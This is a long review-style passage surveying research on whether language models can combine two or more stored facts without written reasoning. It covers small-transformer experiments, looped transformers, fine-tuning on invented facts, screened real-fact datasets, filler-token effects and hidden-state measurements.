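Zhang and colleagues tried to add missing facts to the upper layers of a fully trained model. They collected the model's layer-5 states for entities and relations from composed training questions. For each isolated fact, they fed the matching pair of states into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the object. Accuracy on questions with isolated second hops rose substantially, although the model still saw no composed questions about isolated facts. This is good evidence that the upper layers had lacked those facts. The method is cumbersome as a remedy, because the extra training has to alternate with ordinary training so that the model keeps its other abilities.

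Venuto and Venuto moved atomic facts into the second-hop position by repeating each one with a meaningless placeholder token in front. In a small graph with 200 entities and 20 relations, the model eventually composed isolated facts perfectly, but only when the practised facts also appeared in the new format. On the full graph of 2,000 entities, accuracy had not reached 100% when training ended.

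Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, identify a different gap. A synthetic dataset gives a model no evidence that Lennon as the answer to one question is the same entity as Lennon as the subject of another. They therefore added an *identity bridge*, a set of training examples in which the model reads a bridge entity and must return it unchanged. The training data contained first hops, second hops and these copies, but no composed questions. The models then answered two-hop questions almost perfectly when there was only one first-hop relation, but accuracy fell as the number of first-hop relations rose to nine.

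Lin and colleagues think the identity bridge creates a shortcut. The bridge also works in a one-layer model that adds up the scores each input token gives to each possible answer. Such a model can't look up one fact after another, but training gives "Imagine" a score for Ono because "Imagine" already has a score for Lennon, and Lennon has one for Ono. That would also explain why accuracy falls with more relations, since adding scores can't match each of nine possible answers to the right relation. The evidence that GPT-2 does the same is weaker. Its scores show a similar pattern, and its accuracy falls similarly.

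If Lin and colleagues are right, a model can store a derived fact directly even if no training text stated it. Editing the model's stored fact about Lennon's spouse could then leave the link from "Imagine" to Ono in place. But the effect may be limited to simple data. When Venuto and Venuto tried the identity bridge without composed questions on their graph, where all 20 relations can occur at either hop, two-hop accuracy stayed at zero.

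### One copy for both hops

The upper layers need their own copy of a fact only because they have their own weights. A *looped* or *recurrent-depth* transformer runs the same block of layers several times and feeds the output of each run back in as the input to the next:

$$h^{(r+1)} = f_\theta(h^{(r)}),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the block and $\theta$ its weights. In the first run, the block turns "the performer of Imagine" into a representation of Lennon. In the second, the same weights that answer the direct question about Lennon's spouse can look her up again, now starting from that representation. One stored copy can then serve the direct question and both hops.

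For this to work, the representation of Lennon after the first run must resemble his name as an input. Zhang and colleagues tested for this resemblance in an eight-layer model whose upper four layers share their weights with the lower four. They compared the bridge entity's state after layer 5 in a two-hop question with its state after layer 1 in a direct question. The cosine similarity was 0.81 with shared weights and about zero in a standard model.

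They also tried to imitate weight sharing by training separate layers on the same atomic facts, using the ordinary input vectors for entities and relations. In one version they gave the upper half this training in addition to the usual training. In another they trained each half separately on the atomic facts.

| Model | Only first hop isolated | Only second hop isolated | Both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
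| Standard | over 80% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Extra training for the upper half | 6% | almost 100% | 4% |
| Separate training for each half | 25% | high | 15% |
| Shared weights | 97% | 97% | 84% |

Zhang and colleagues' appendix gives lower figures for shared weights, 80% with an isolated first hop and 60% with two isolated facts. Both are still far better than the results with separately trained halves. A second copy in the upper layers seems insufficient if the lower layers don't deliver the bridge entity in a form the upper layers can use.

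Looping, or running the same layers more than once, can help a small model learn to compose two isolated facts. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer block on the same amount of data as Wang and colleagues. The model never learned to compose the facts when the block ran once. It learned after about 7,000 passes through the data when the block ran twice, and after about 2,000 when it ran four times. A standard eight-layer model failed, although it does as much computation as two runs of the block. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that looping also discourages a model from memorizing two-hop answers within a single run. Feeding token embeddings back into the loop alongside the hidden states strengthened this effect and improved final accuracy.

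Looped models can also follow much longer chains. Kohli and colleagues taught shorter chains first and prepared 15,000 composed facts for each chain length. A model that ran its block eight times learned chains of up to 16 hops. Running the block more times at test time extended this to 24 hops without further training, but running it too many times made the answers worse. Unlike Yao and colleagues, they did not need more data per chain length as the chains grew. However, they used a different graph with only 200 entities and 10 relations, so weight sharing may not be the only reason for the difference.

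If a model stores a single copy of each fact, changing Lennon's spouse should change both the direct answer and the two-hop answer. But sharing weights between layers doesn't guarantee this. The models that He and colleagues tested shared weights this way and still couldn't use newly fine-tuned facts as second hops.

### How far this carries over to real text

Most of these experiments use entities of one token each, so a single hidden state can hold all the information the model needs about the bridge entity. The name "John Lennon" takes more than one token, and a text can also refer to him as "Lennon" or "the former Beatle". A model may have been trained on a fact with one of these names but not with another.

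Zhang and colleagues also tested looped models on natural-language questions from Wikidata5M, a large collection of real facts. Unlike random graphs, real facts have patterns that let a model guess, so to limit guessing they capped each answer at 20% of the questions for any pair of relations. The model with GPT-2's design reached 79% accuracy when only the second hop was isolated and 66% when both were. To get enough composed questions, they had to build the dataset around the 100 best-connected people. They used 7.2 composed facts per atomic fact for training, compared with the ratio of only about 0.5 they cite for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a standard set of multi-hop questions.

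Ye and colleagues argue that a high ratio is realistic because ordinary text probably mentions most entities in many connected contexts. That is plausible for Lennon but less so for an obscure person, and they don't measure it. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on their synthetic data. It went through the same three stages, but its accuracy on isolated first hops fluctuated widely. They regard their findings as preliminary guidance for large language models, which also often fail to combine separately learned facts but have training data that are much harder to control.

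## Pretrained models taught invented facts

Researchers can regain some of that control by teaching a pretrained model invented facts. A model that has never read about a fictional Russ can't have memorized where his spouse was born. Suppose it then learns from separate fine-tuning documents that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. If it immediately answers "Showing" when asked where Russ's spouse was born, it must have combined the two facts or guessed, and researchers can measure how often guessing works. Balesni and colleagues built four experiments on this idea.

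### Two invented facts

They invented 693 chains like the one from Russ to Hay to Showing. For 450 of them, the training data contained both facts and the two-hop question, answered both immediately and with a chain of thought. For the other 243, it contained only the two separate facts, and the two-hop questions were kept for the test. Each question came in 30 paraphrases, which made 68,580 question-answer pairs. Varied wording matters because a model can memorize a text without being able to use its content. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models that had memorized invented biographies almost perfectly could answer practically no questions about them, and training on more varied biographies helped.

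Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the individual facts and could combine them with chain of thought. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy on the held-out questions was no better than chance. The two open models didn't even give the right city extra probability, since their loss on the correct answers stayed about the same as on answers shuffled between questions.

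The first version of the paper, from 2024, called this failure the *two-hop curse*. The name echoes the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". The revised version of September 2025 keeps the result but concludes from the later experiments that language models can perform latent composition.

The small models of the previous sections would probably have failed this test too. No training question uses the facts about Russ and Hay in a composition, so both facts are isolated, and standard small transformers never learned to chain two isolated facts. The training data also did little to favor composing over memorizing. A model that memorizes the data stores 1,386 single facts and 450 composed answers. By the storage count used for small models, a model that composes stores the same 1,386 facts and second copies of the 450 birthplaces that serve as second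 hops, so composing saves no storage. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio of composed to single facts may be too low, but doubt that ordinary training data necessarily has a higher one.

### Forcing the order and the bridge entity

A model might also fail because it stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were stored in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, so this problem alone would leave accuracy near 50%. They still tested this explanation by training Llama's layers 0 to 12 on the spouses, layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, and then all layers on the two-hop questions. After two rounds, the loss on held-out questions was slightly lower but still close to chance.

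They then tried to make the model represent the bridge entity, by adding a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{LM} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{LM}$ is the ordinary language-modelling loss and $c$ is the weight of the extra term, $\mathcal{L}_{aux}$. This term applies to the hidden state after layer 10, at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity. One version of it is low when the logit lens decodes that state as "Hay", and the other is low when the state points in the same direction as the model's input vector for "Hay".

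Neither version raised immediate accuracy. The extra term fell to zero on the training questions but stayed high on the held-out ones, so the model had learned to represent only the bridge entities from the training questions. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the model would find Hay's birthplace if it represented Hay. The extra term also doesn't reward the model for using the bridge entity in a second lookup, which Balesni and colleagues list as a limitation.

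### Facts that share a document or a prompt

In the third experiment, the two facts of each chain always appeared in the same training document, in logical order. After this training, Llama answered some held-out two-hop questions correctly without chain of thought. It also did so without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed in with the facts of ten other chains. This second result provides little evidence about facts stored in the weights, because the model can use attention to retrieve both facts from the prompt.

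Balesni and colleagues count the same-document result as composition, but it may reflect direct storage. When the model learns to predict "Showing" in "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing", it can also see "Russ". Training can therefore link Russ directly to Showing, as Balesni and colleagues themselves suggest. Using invented facts rules out answers memorized in pretraining, but not links that form during fine-tuning. Giving Russ a different spouse could test for such links, but they did not do this.

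Sentences about Russ and Hay's heights and their love of climbing made little difference when placed between the two facts, but facts about other couples lowered accuracy. With ten other couples, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss stayed better than chance. We would expect this from a link built on co-occurrence, because each city then follows eleven people's names instead of one, but this result doesn't rule out composition.

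Facts from different documents can also end up side by side in training. Developers usually *pack* several documents into one training sequence to avoid wasting computation on padding. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, tested how packing affects models' ability to answer multi-hop questions. They trained three small Llama and Gemma models further on the Wikipedia articles behind two question sets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Each pack was drawn from the list of articles for one question, some needed for the answer and others only related. The models then learned to answer questions without access to the articles.

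Llama 3.2 3B answered 56.7% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with one article per sequence, 67.5% with six, and 62.6% with ten. When Prato and colleagues blocked Gemma 2 2B from attending from one article to another, the gain from packs of two shrank from between 5 and 6 percentage points to less than 3. The gain also depended on changing the packs between passes. When the same articles shared a sequence in the same order on every pass, Gemma's accuracy was 57.0%, slightly below the 58.6% it reached without packing.

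So the benefit doesn't seem to come from fixed links between particular articles. The models write out the articles they recall before they answer, so they don't perform latent composition in the sense used here, despite the paper's title. The study shows that packing helps a model recall the right premises, but not whether it helps the model combine them without writing them out.

### One invented fact and one real one

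For the fourth experiment, Balesni and colleagues made 17 small datasets, each linking about 20 fictional people to real things. One fact is that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama on these facts alone, then asked it questions such as who created her favourite language. The invented fact supplies the first hop, and the second, that Martin Odersky created Scala, has to come from pretraining.

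Llama recalled the invented facts with over 99% accuracy and the real ones with about 65%. Its immediate answers to the two-hop questions were correct about 20% of the time, clearly above chance. Because no document can have linked Hassan-Virtanen to Odersky, this is much better evidence of composition than the same-document result.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) repeated the test on 1,380 two-hop questions. The model answered 17% correctly after plain fine-tuning, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 11% and 66%. The paper attributes the gap to the form in which fine-tuning writes a fact into the weights, and its editing method closes much of the gap.

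Success also varied a lot with the kind of entity. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, found that some facts a model can recall do little to help it learn new ones. They assigned each continent an arbitrary animal but never stated the rule to the models. They taught models that Paris goes with "crab", for example, and tested whether the models also paired Munich with "crab". They did the same with 70 relations in eleven models. Success was closely correlated with whether a simple linear classifier could read the original fact, such as a city's continent, from the model's hidden states before fine-tuning (0.87 to 0.92 within each model). The correlation remained after they controlled for how well the model recalled the fact. The same property might explain why only some real facts combine with invented ones, but Mehri and Schütze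 did not test such two-hop questions.

### Where fine-tuning puts a usable fact

The half-invented design comes from *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024). In one dataset, the new fact is the first hop: the model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and must name the language spoken in his city. In the other, the new fact is the second hop: the model learns that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and must name the mayor of the city that contains Sensoji temple. The main model tested, OLMo-7b, learned to do both, although the results depended on the learning rate. Small models could use a fact as a second hop only after being trained on it in that position.

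Feng and colleagues explain this with *extractive structures*, groups of attention heads and MLPs that together get a new fact out of the weights and into an answer. *Informative* components store the new fact. *Upstream* components process the question into a query for it, and *downstream* components turn what comes back into the answer, for example from Tokyo to Japanese. To find the informative ones, they give a single component $C$ its fine-tuned weights $W'_C$, leave the rest of the model as it was before fine-tuning, and measure the gain in a score $R$, such as the log-probability of the right answer:

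$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R.$$

For downstream components, they keep the old weights but supply the input $z'_C$ that the component would receive if all earlier layers were fine-tuned:

$$D_C = R[y_C \leftarrow f_C(z'_C, W_C)] - R,$$

where $f_C$ is the component's computation and $y_C$ its output. A component counts as upstream if replacing its output with a constant does more damage once the later layers have been fine-tuned.

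When the new fact was the first hop, the informative components were mainly MLPs in the early and middle layers, at the tokens of John Doe's name. When it was the second hop, they were mainly in the late layers, at the last token. Feng and colleagues checked this by freezing some of the layers during fine-tuning. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among all the answers in the test set, where 0 is best.

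| Layers frozen | New fact, first-hop dataset | Its consequence | New fact, second-hop dataset | Its consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The model stated the new fact perfectly whichever layers were frozen, so asking for the fact directly doesn't show which of its consequences the model will infer. Normal fine-tuning stores the fact in both the early and late layers, and Feng and colleagues conclude that an editor should change a fact at every depth. *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, which copies selected fine-tuned weights into the original model, also finds two pathways for retrieving a new fact, one at the entity's tokens and one at the final token. Either pathway is sometimes enough on its own, but in other cases the model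 needs both.

### How pretraining could teach a model to use new facts

Feng and colleagues propose that extractive structures form when a model has already stored a fact and is then trained on one of its consequences. The model can memorize the consequence or learn to derive it from the stored fact. If the consequence comes first in training, the model has no stored fact to derive it from.

To test this, Feng and colleagues assigned a random animal to each city and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If John Doe "dax" Tokyo and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe "wug" the tiger. They trained models on these facts and their consequences in different orders, then taught the models "dax" facts about new people and tested them on the matching "wug" statements. All the models learned their training statements. Models that had seen the facts first, or facts and consequences mixed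 together, did far better on the new people than models that had seen the consequences first. The consequences-first models also improved a little, which the researchers can't yet explain.

They also tried to isolate what the model learns from the consequences. They trained it on a set of facts $F$ and then on their consequences, and took the difference between the weights before and after the second stage. They added this difference to a model trained on other facts $F'$, in which the same people had different cities:

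$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{F'} + (W_{F,\,\text{Impl}_F} - W_F).$$

The combined model ranked the consequences of its own facts at 1.13 on average, compared with 9.13 before the graft. With a control graft from a model trained on the consequences without the facts, the rank was 8.38. But the first graft also improved the rank of the original consequences from 8.55 to 3.30, although these no longer followed from the model's facts. Training on the consequences had therefore both taught the model to derive them and stored some of them directly.

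### Why two invented facts might fail

Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model can't use a fact as an input if it learned that fact as an output. Training on Russ's marriage produces a hidden state that makes the model output "Hay", while training on Hay's birthplace teaches a lookup that starts from "Hay" as an input word. Nothing in training makes the two representations match. Chain of thought avoids the mismatch because the model writes out "Hay", which then becomes an input word.

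Zhang and colleagues found something similar in small models, whose upper layers mostly learn to pass a retrieved entity on to the output. The hypothesis could also explain why Scala works as a bridge entity, since it appeared many times in pretraining as both an answer and a subject. Balesni and colleagues call the success with half-invented chains surprising and don't explain it.

The results of Feng and colleagues suggest that whether the bridge entity is real matters more than how many facts are invented. Their bridge entities are real cities, and models succeeded with new facts at either hop. In the fully invented chains, the bridge entity is invented too. To separate the two explanations, an experiment could teach a model that John Doe lives in Tokyo and that Tokyo has a fictional new mayor, then ask for the mayor of John Doe's city. Neither group reports such a test.

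### Whether fine-tuning is a fair test

These failures may come from brief fine-tuning and may not apply to facts learned in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues raise this objection, citing Jain, Kirk and colleagues, who ask whether fine-tuning creates new abilities or only modifies existing ones. In the experiments where every fact was invented, the open models were trained on the data only once, without the weight decay that helps small models move from memorizing to composing. A well-known real fact appears in many more documents and contexts than these invented facts did. The small-model results don't reliably show what happens in pretraining either, since Zhang and Chen report small models that compose isolated facts when trained to predict every token.

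Balesni and colleagues reply that the models' success with chain of thought shows that the 30 paraphrases teach the fact and not just a sentence. They add that the reversal curse affects facts learned in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning, which suggests that models represent both kinds similarly. Neither argument settles the matter, because chain of thought only requires a model to recall each fact when given its subject, and the reversal curse is a different failure.

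The half-invented chains are a better answer, because in them a briefly trained fact did combine with another one. In preliminary tests, Balesni and colleagues also found that the learning rate, the number of passes and the paraphrasing did not explain the contrast with the fully invented chains. So brief fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, but a bridge entity known only from brief fine-tuning might still be too poorly represented to link the two facts. Balesni and colleagues warn that an artificial set-up can itself cause failures, and note that the gap between immediate and chain-of-thought answers on real facts may be narrowing as models grow.

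The objection matters less for knowledge editing, because an edit is itself a brief, targeted change. Making Elvis Presley the performer of "Imagine" most resembles the half-invented case, since the new first hop leads to a real person whose spouse the model has already learned. But the weights already store a performer for "Imagine", and possibly an answer about his spouse, whereas they held no earlier favourite language for Nadia Hassan-Virtanen to compete with Scala.

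## Pretrained models asked about real facts without written reasoning

Balesni and colleagues could rule out answers memorized in pretraining because they used invented facts. Texts about real facts may already contain the combined answer, so tests on real facts have to use questions that no text is likely to have answered.

### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues named the basic failure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, first posted in 2022. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. As Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, define it, the *compositionality gap* is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those for which it knows both facts:

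$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{number with both facts right and the two-hop answer wrong}}{\text{number with both facts right}}.$$

The gap excludes questions that a model gets wrong because it lacks one of the facts. It did not shrink as the GPT-3 models grew. Karmim, Martí and colleagues note in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) that it persisted up to 175 billion parameters.

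In newer models, size helps somewhat. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured a gap of 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) and 39% for the largest (405 billion), though the gap did not shrink between 70 and 405 billion. These figures are averages over four tasks, two of which don't chain facts about entities (one asks for the Spanish translation of a word's antonym).

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters on 20 chains. The models knew nearly all the individual facts but answered only 11 or 12 of the two-hop questions correctly. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country, so they seem to have completed only the first hop.

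### Screening out shortcuts

A right answer is harder to interpret, because it may come from a shortcut. Yang and colleagues searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues had used. For 85% of them, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document. One such document doesn't mean that a model learned the link, but a right answer to these questions can't rule out that it did.

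Yang and colleagues therefore built SOCRATES, a dataset first posted in 2024 and published in 2025. They screened the questions in four steps:

1. They chose pairs of facts that are each well known but that people rarely write down in combination.
2. They removed a question if any name for its first entity shared a document with any name for its answer. The search covered about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections.
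3. They removed questions with a bridge entity that is easy to guess, such as the country of the University of Washington. For this they asked two other language models to guess the country from the name alone.
4. For each model they tested, they ignored a question if the model still gave the right answer when the first entity was missing, or if it wrote out the bridge entity before answering.

This left 7,232 questions before the fourth step. *Latent composability* is the share a model answers correctly among the remaining questions for which it knows both facts. Apart from these exclusions, it is one minus the compositionality gap. The two best of the 41 models scored as follows:

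| Model | All questions | Country as bridge | Year as bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

The overall scores are low mainly because 6,975 of the questions have a year as the bridge. Only 166 have a country, and 123 of those ask for a national anthem, so the roughly 80% figure covers a narrow range of facts. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, its composability rose from 7.6% to 92.8%.

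Yang and colleagues also made a comparison set with nearly the same mix of question types but without the screening. Average composability was about three times as high on this set.

To check that the document search approximated secret training data well enough, Yang and colleagues also removed country questions whose first entity and answer appeared together in Google Search results. Among the five models with enough questions left, composability fell by only 3% of its previous value on average.

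They could avoid the approximation with OLMo 7B, because its training text is public in the order used for training. They found 110 questions for which OLMo could recall both facts at some point in training and for which the first entity and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. OLMo answered 13 of these correctly at some point, 12 of them only after it had learned both facts. The number is small, but it is good evidence that ordinary pretraining can produce latent composition.

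### Why countries and years might differ

Yang and colleagues speculate that models more often learn facts about countries together, or already in composed form. The small-model results suggest a more specific version of this idea, since those models could use a fact as a second hop only after being trained on it in that position. Writers often describe a country without naming it, for instance as the place where someone was born, and then state a fact about it. Few texts mention who won a Nobel Prize in the year of someone's birth. A model could therefore have been trained many times on the step from Cambodia to its anthem, even if no text mentions that anthem together with a particular Cambodian university.

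SOCRATES doesn't rule out that models instead reach the answer by adding up separate associations. A Cambodian university and the Cambodian anthem both appear near many other Cambodian names. The university's name might then make everything Cambodian more likely, while the word "anthem" makes all anthems more likely, so the Cambodian anthem would get the highest total. Lin and colleagues describe an additive shortcut of this kind in small models. It would work much less well when a year links the two facts, because a person born in 1954 has little connection with that year's prizewinners. The fourth screening step removes the university from the question, but it never removes only the words about the university's location. Asking for "the anthem of the university" would be a better test. If the model still named the Cambodian anthem, an edit to the university's location might not change its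 two-hop answer.

Yang and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step internally and to use the person's birth year, but its composability on questions involving years stayed low, at 6.1%.

### Exposure during pretraining

To test the role of exposure, Karmim and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For half of the people, the training text could also contain composed statements, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." The other half had only plain biographies, and their friends and enemies also came from that half.

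The researchers then fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about three-quarters of the exposed people. They tested them on the remaining exposed people and on the unexposed half. The table shows four of the ten conditions:

| Composed text added in pretraining | Exposed people | Unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences that omit the friend's or enemy's name | 54% | 1% |
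| Sentences that include the name | 2% | 2% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as structured records | 76% | 1% |

Accuracy on unexposed people stayed at chance in every condition, although in the first condition the models recalled 97% of the single facts about them. Karmim and colleagues conclude that latent composition requires exposure to composed text in pretraining.

The success with exposed people is weaker evidence of composition. The sentence about Halloway's friend already contains the answer to "Where was Marcus Halloway's friend born?" Karmim and colleagues kept the test questions out of fine-tuning, but they don't describe keeping the matching statements out of pretraining, so the models may have stored the answers. They also suggest that the added text creates associations specific to each person rather than a reusable way of composing facts.

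A breakdown in their appendix also supports this conclusion. The model that answered 76% of the two-hop questions correctly named the right friend or enemy only 60% of the time, even though every two-hop question involves a friend or an enemy. We wouldn't expect this from a model that has to identify the friend or enemy first. But this is only weak evidence, because the main results report 99% accuracy for the same model on single facts, which is hard to reconcile with the 60%.

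The failure with unexposed people doesn't show which hop lacked practice, because neither those people nor their friends appeared in any composed text. In the SOCRATES country questions, by contrast, the university may be obscure, but its country has probably appeared in many composed statements in the model's training data. Karmim and colleagues also leave open whether long texts that happen to mention related facts together could substitute for composed statements.

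### Greenblatt's test of newer models

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, made memorized answers unlikely in another way, by combining unrelated facts. Most of his questions require finding a number and then using it to look up another fact. One question is who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. A three-hop version can also require finding the prizewinner's year of birth.

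Greenblatt chose question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. He also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson. Unlike SOCRATES, the test relies on unusual combinations of entities, rather than a search of training text, to avoid entities that appear in the same document. A few could still share a document, but that could hardly account for a high score.

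The models had to answer immediately. In some runs, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer as *filler tokens*, which are text with no relevant content.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly with its best prompt format. Every model was at or near chance on four hops. In a separate post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt described Opus 4's three-hop results as close to chance, so its 7% barely counts as a success. Opus 4 still did better than the newer Opus 4.5.

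These scores count every question, including any that required a fact the model didn't know. Missing facts could explain some of GPT-4's failures, but not those of Opus 4.5, which knew 99.7% of the single facts and answered 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Opus 4.5 also answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions when the prompt contained tables of the relevant facts and repeated the problem. Its difficulty seems to be retrieving one fact after another from its weights.

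A related test by Greenblatt supports this. He asked models to add two numbers that they had to recall, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. Models can look up both numbers at once, as small models do when comparing values. He then asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, which requires another lookup after the addition. With the best prompt for each model, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 7.3% for Opus 4.5 and from 89.0% to 36.0% for Gemini 3 Pro.

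Users can't turn off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt began its reply for it, showed it 20 worked examples without reasoning, and marked any reply that returned reasoning as wrong. This unusual set-up could have lowered Gemini's scores, or raised them if the model sometimes reasoned and the service he used to reach it didn't return the reasoning. He put the chance that such hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the results at a bit less than 10%. The model's failure on four-hop questions supports his estimate, since written reasoning should have helped there too.

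Results also depend on which facts the questions use. On a set of two-hop questions about more familiar facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. A single percentage therefore can't describe how well a model combines facts.

### How filler tokens help

The filler is the same for every question, so its wording can't contain an intermediate answer. Redwood Research reports that language models released before 2024 did not benefit from filler tokens, while Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to 51% with them on a set of competition mathematics problems.

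Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found the effect in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They asked the models for facts such as the last letter of an Indian state's capital. Filler raised accuracy from 61% to 70% for DeepSeek and from 69% to 75% for Kimi. In a test with DeepSeek, dots, numbers and the alphabet helped about equally, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help.

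Filler tokens must come after the question for the model to draw on the question at those positions. The model runs all its layers at each of these tokens, which gives it more places to look up and hold facts. Filler doesn't remove the limit that depth sets on latent composition. In a task with several arithmetic steps, Brauer and colleagues found the intermediate values in the same layer order with and without filler, but the values were spread across more positions with filler.

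The answers also depend on the model's internal state at the filler tokens. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different recalled facts, and copied this state from the first question into the second. The first question's answer typically rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

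### Longer chains in 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, seems to be much better at long chains. In an informal comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, both had to answer 24 newly written questions at once, at least 20 times each. Four of the questions ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom an airport is named, and only the description of the airport changes:

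| The airport serves | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same capital, with the river described as the longest through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same capital, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The right answer is the same in all four cases, so a model that guessed it from the end of the chain should do equally well on each. Astra does worse with every added step. It could still skip some steps, for instance by linking the Danube directly to Belgrade. The service reported no reasoning tokens for any of the answers. The four questions come from a set the tester picked as especially instructive, and they share most of their wording, so they don't measure Astra's general accuracy.

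The tester describes Astra as a looped transformer and suspects that looping explains the improvement. That would fit the results from small models that learned longer chains by running the same layers repeatedly. But Astra also differs from Sol in other ways, and the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the improvement.

### Familiar questions

Some models can therefore compose real facts latently, and the best models have become much better at it. But researchers could show this only by choosing questions that training texts don't answer. SOCRATES would exclude the "Imagine" question and questions about many other derived facts that someone might want to correct or delete.

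A model's success on strange questions can't show how it answers familiar ones. The threefold drop in composability after screening suggests that shortcuts produce many of the correct answers to ordinary questions, although the screening may also have left facts that are harder to combine. Khandelwal and Pavlick likewise found many correct answers with no readable trace of the bridge entity inside the model. Even a model that composes as well as Astra could have stored the answer to the "Imagine" question after training on many texts about Lennon and Ono.

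## Measurements inside pretrained models

A correct answer to a familiar question doesn't show how the model reached it, so researchers also check whether the bridge entity appears in the model's hidden states and whether the answer depends on that entity.

### Recalling the bridge entity and using it

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tried to measure both with TwoHopFact, a dataset of 45,595 two-hop prompts based on facts from Wikidata, a public database. The prompts fall into 52 types, such as prompts about the mother of a song's singer. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is his mother, Lula. The researchers tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

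For the first hop, they used the logit lens to read the probability of Stevie Wonder's name at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'". They then changed the description so that it no longer fitted him, using either a different song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or a different relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the model ignored the description, the original wording would give the higher probability about half the time. In the best layer of the smallest model, the original wording gave the higher probability in 71% of cases when they changed the song and 63% when they changed the relation. For the largest model, the figures were 78% and 76%. Changing the relation is the harder test, because the song's title alone may raise the probability of Stevie Wonder's name.

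For the second hop, they compared the two-hop prompt with the direct prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". A *consistency score* measures how similar the model's predictions are for the two prompts:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_2, p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_1, p_2).$$

Here $p_2$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token after the two-hop and the direct prompt, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts the other. Yang and colleagues then shifted the hidden state $x$ at the end of the description in the direction that most quickly raises recall of Stevie Wonder:

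$$\hat{x} = x + \alpha \nabla_x \text{EntRec}(x),$$

where EntRec is the log-probability of his name under the logit lens and $\alpha$ is the size of the shift. They calculated whether a very small shift would make the two predictions more similar. In the best layer, it did so for 64% of prompts in the smallest model, 65% in the middle one and 61% in the largest, compared with 50% in an untrained model. So larger models recalled the bridge entity more reliably, but by this measure they made no more use of it.

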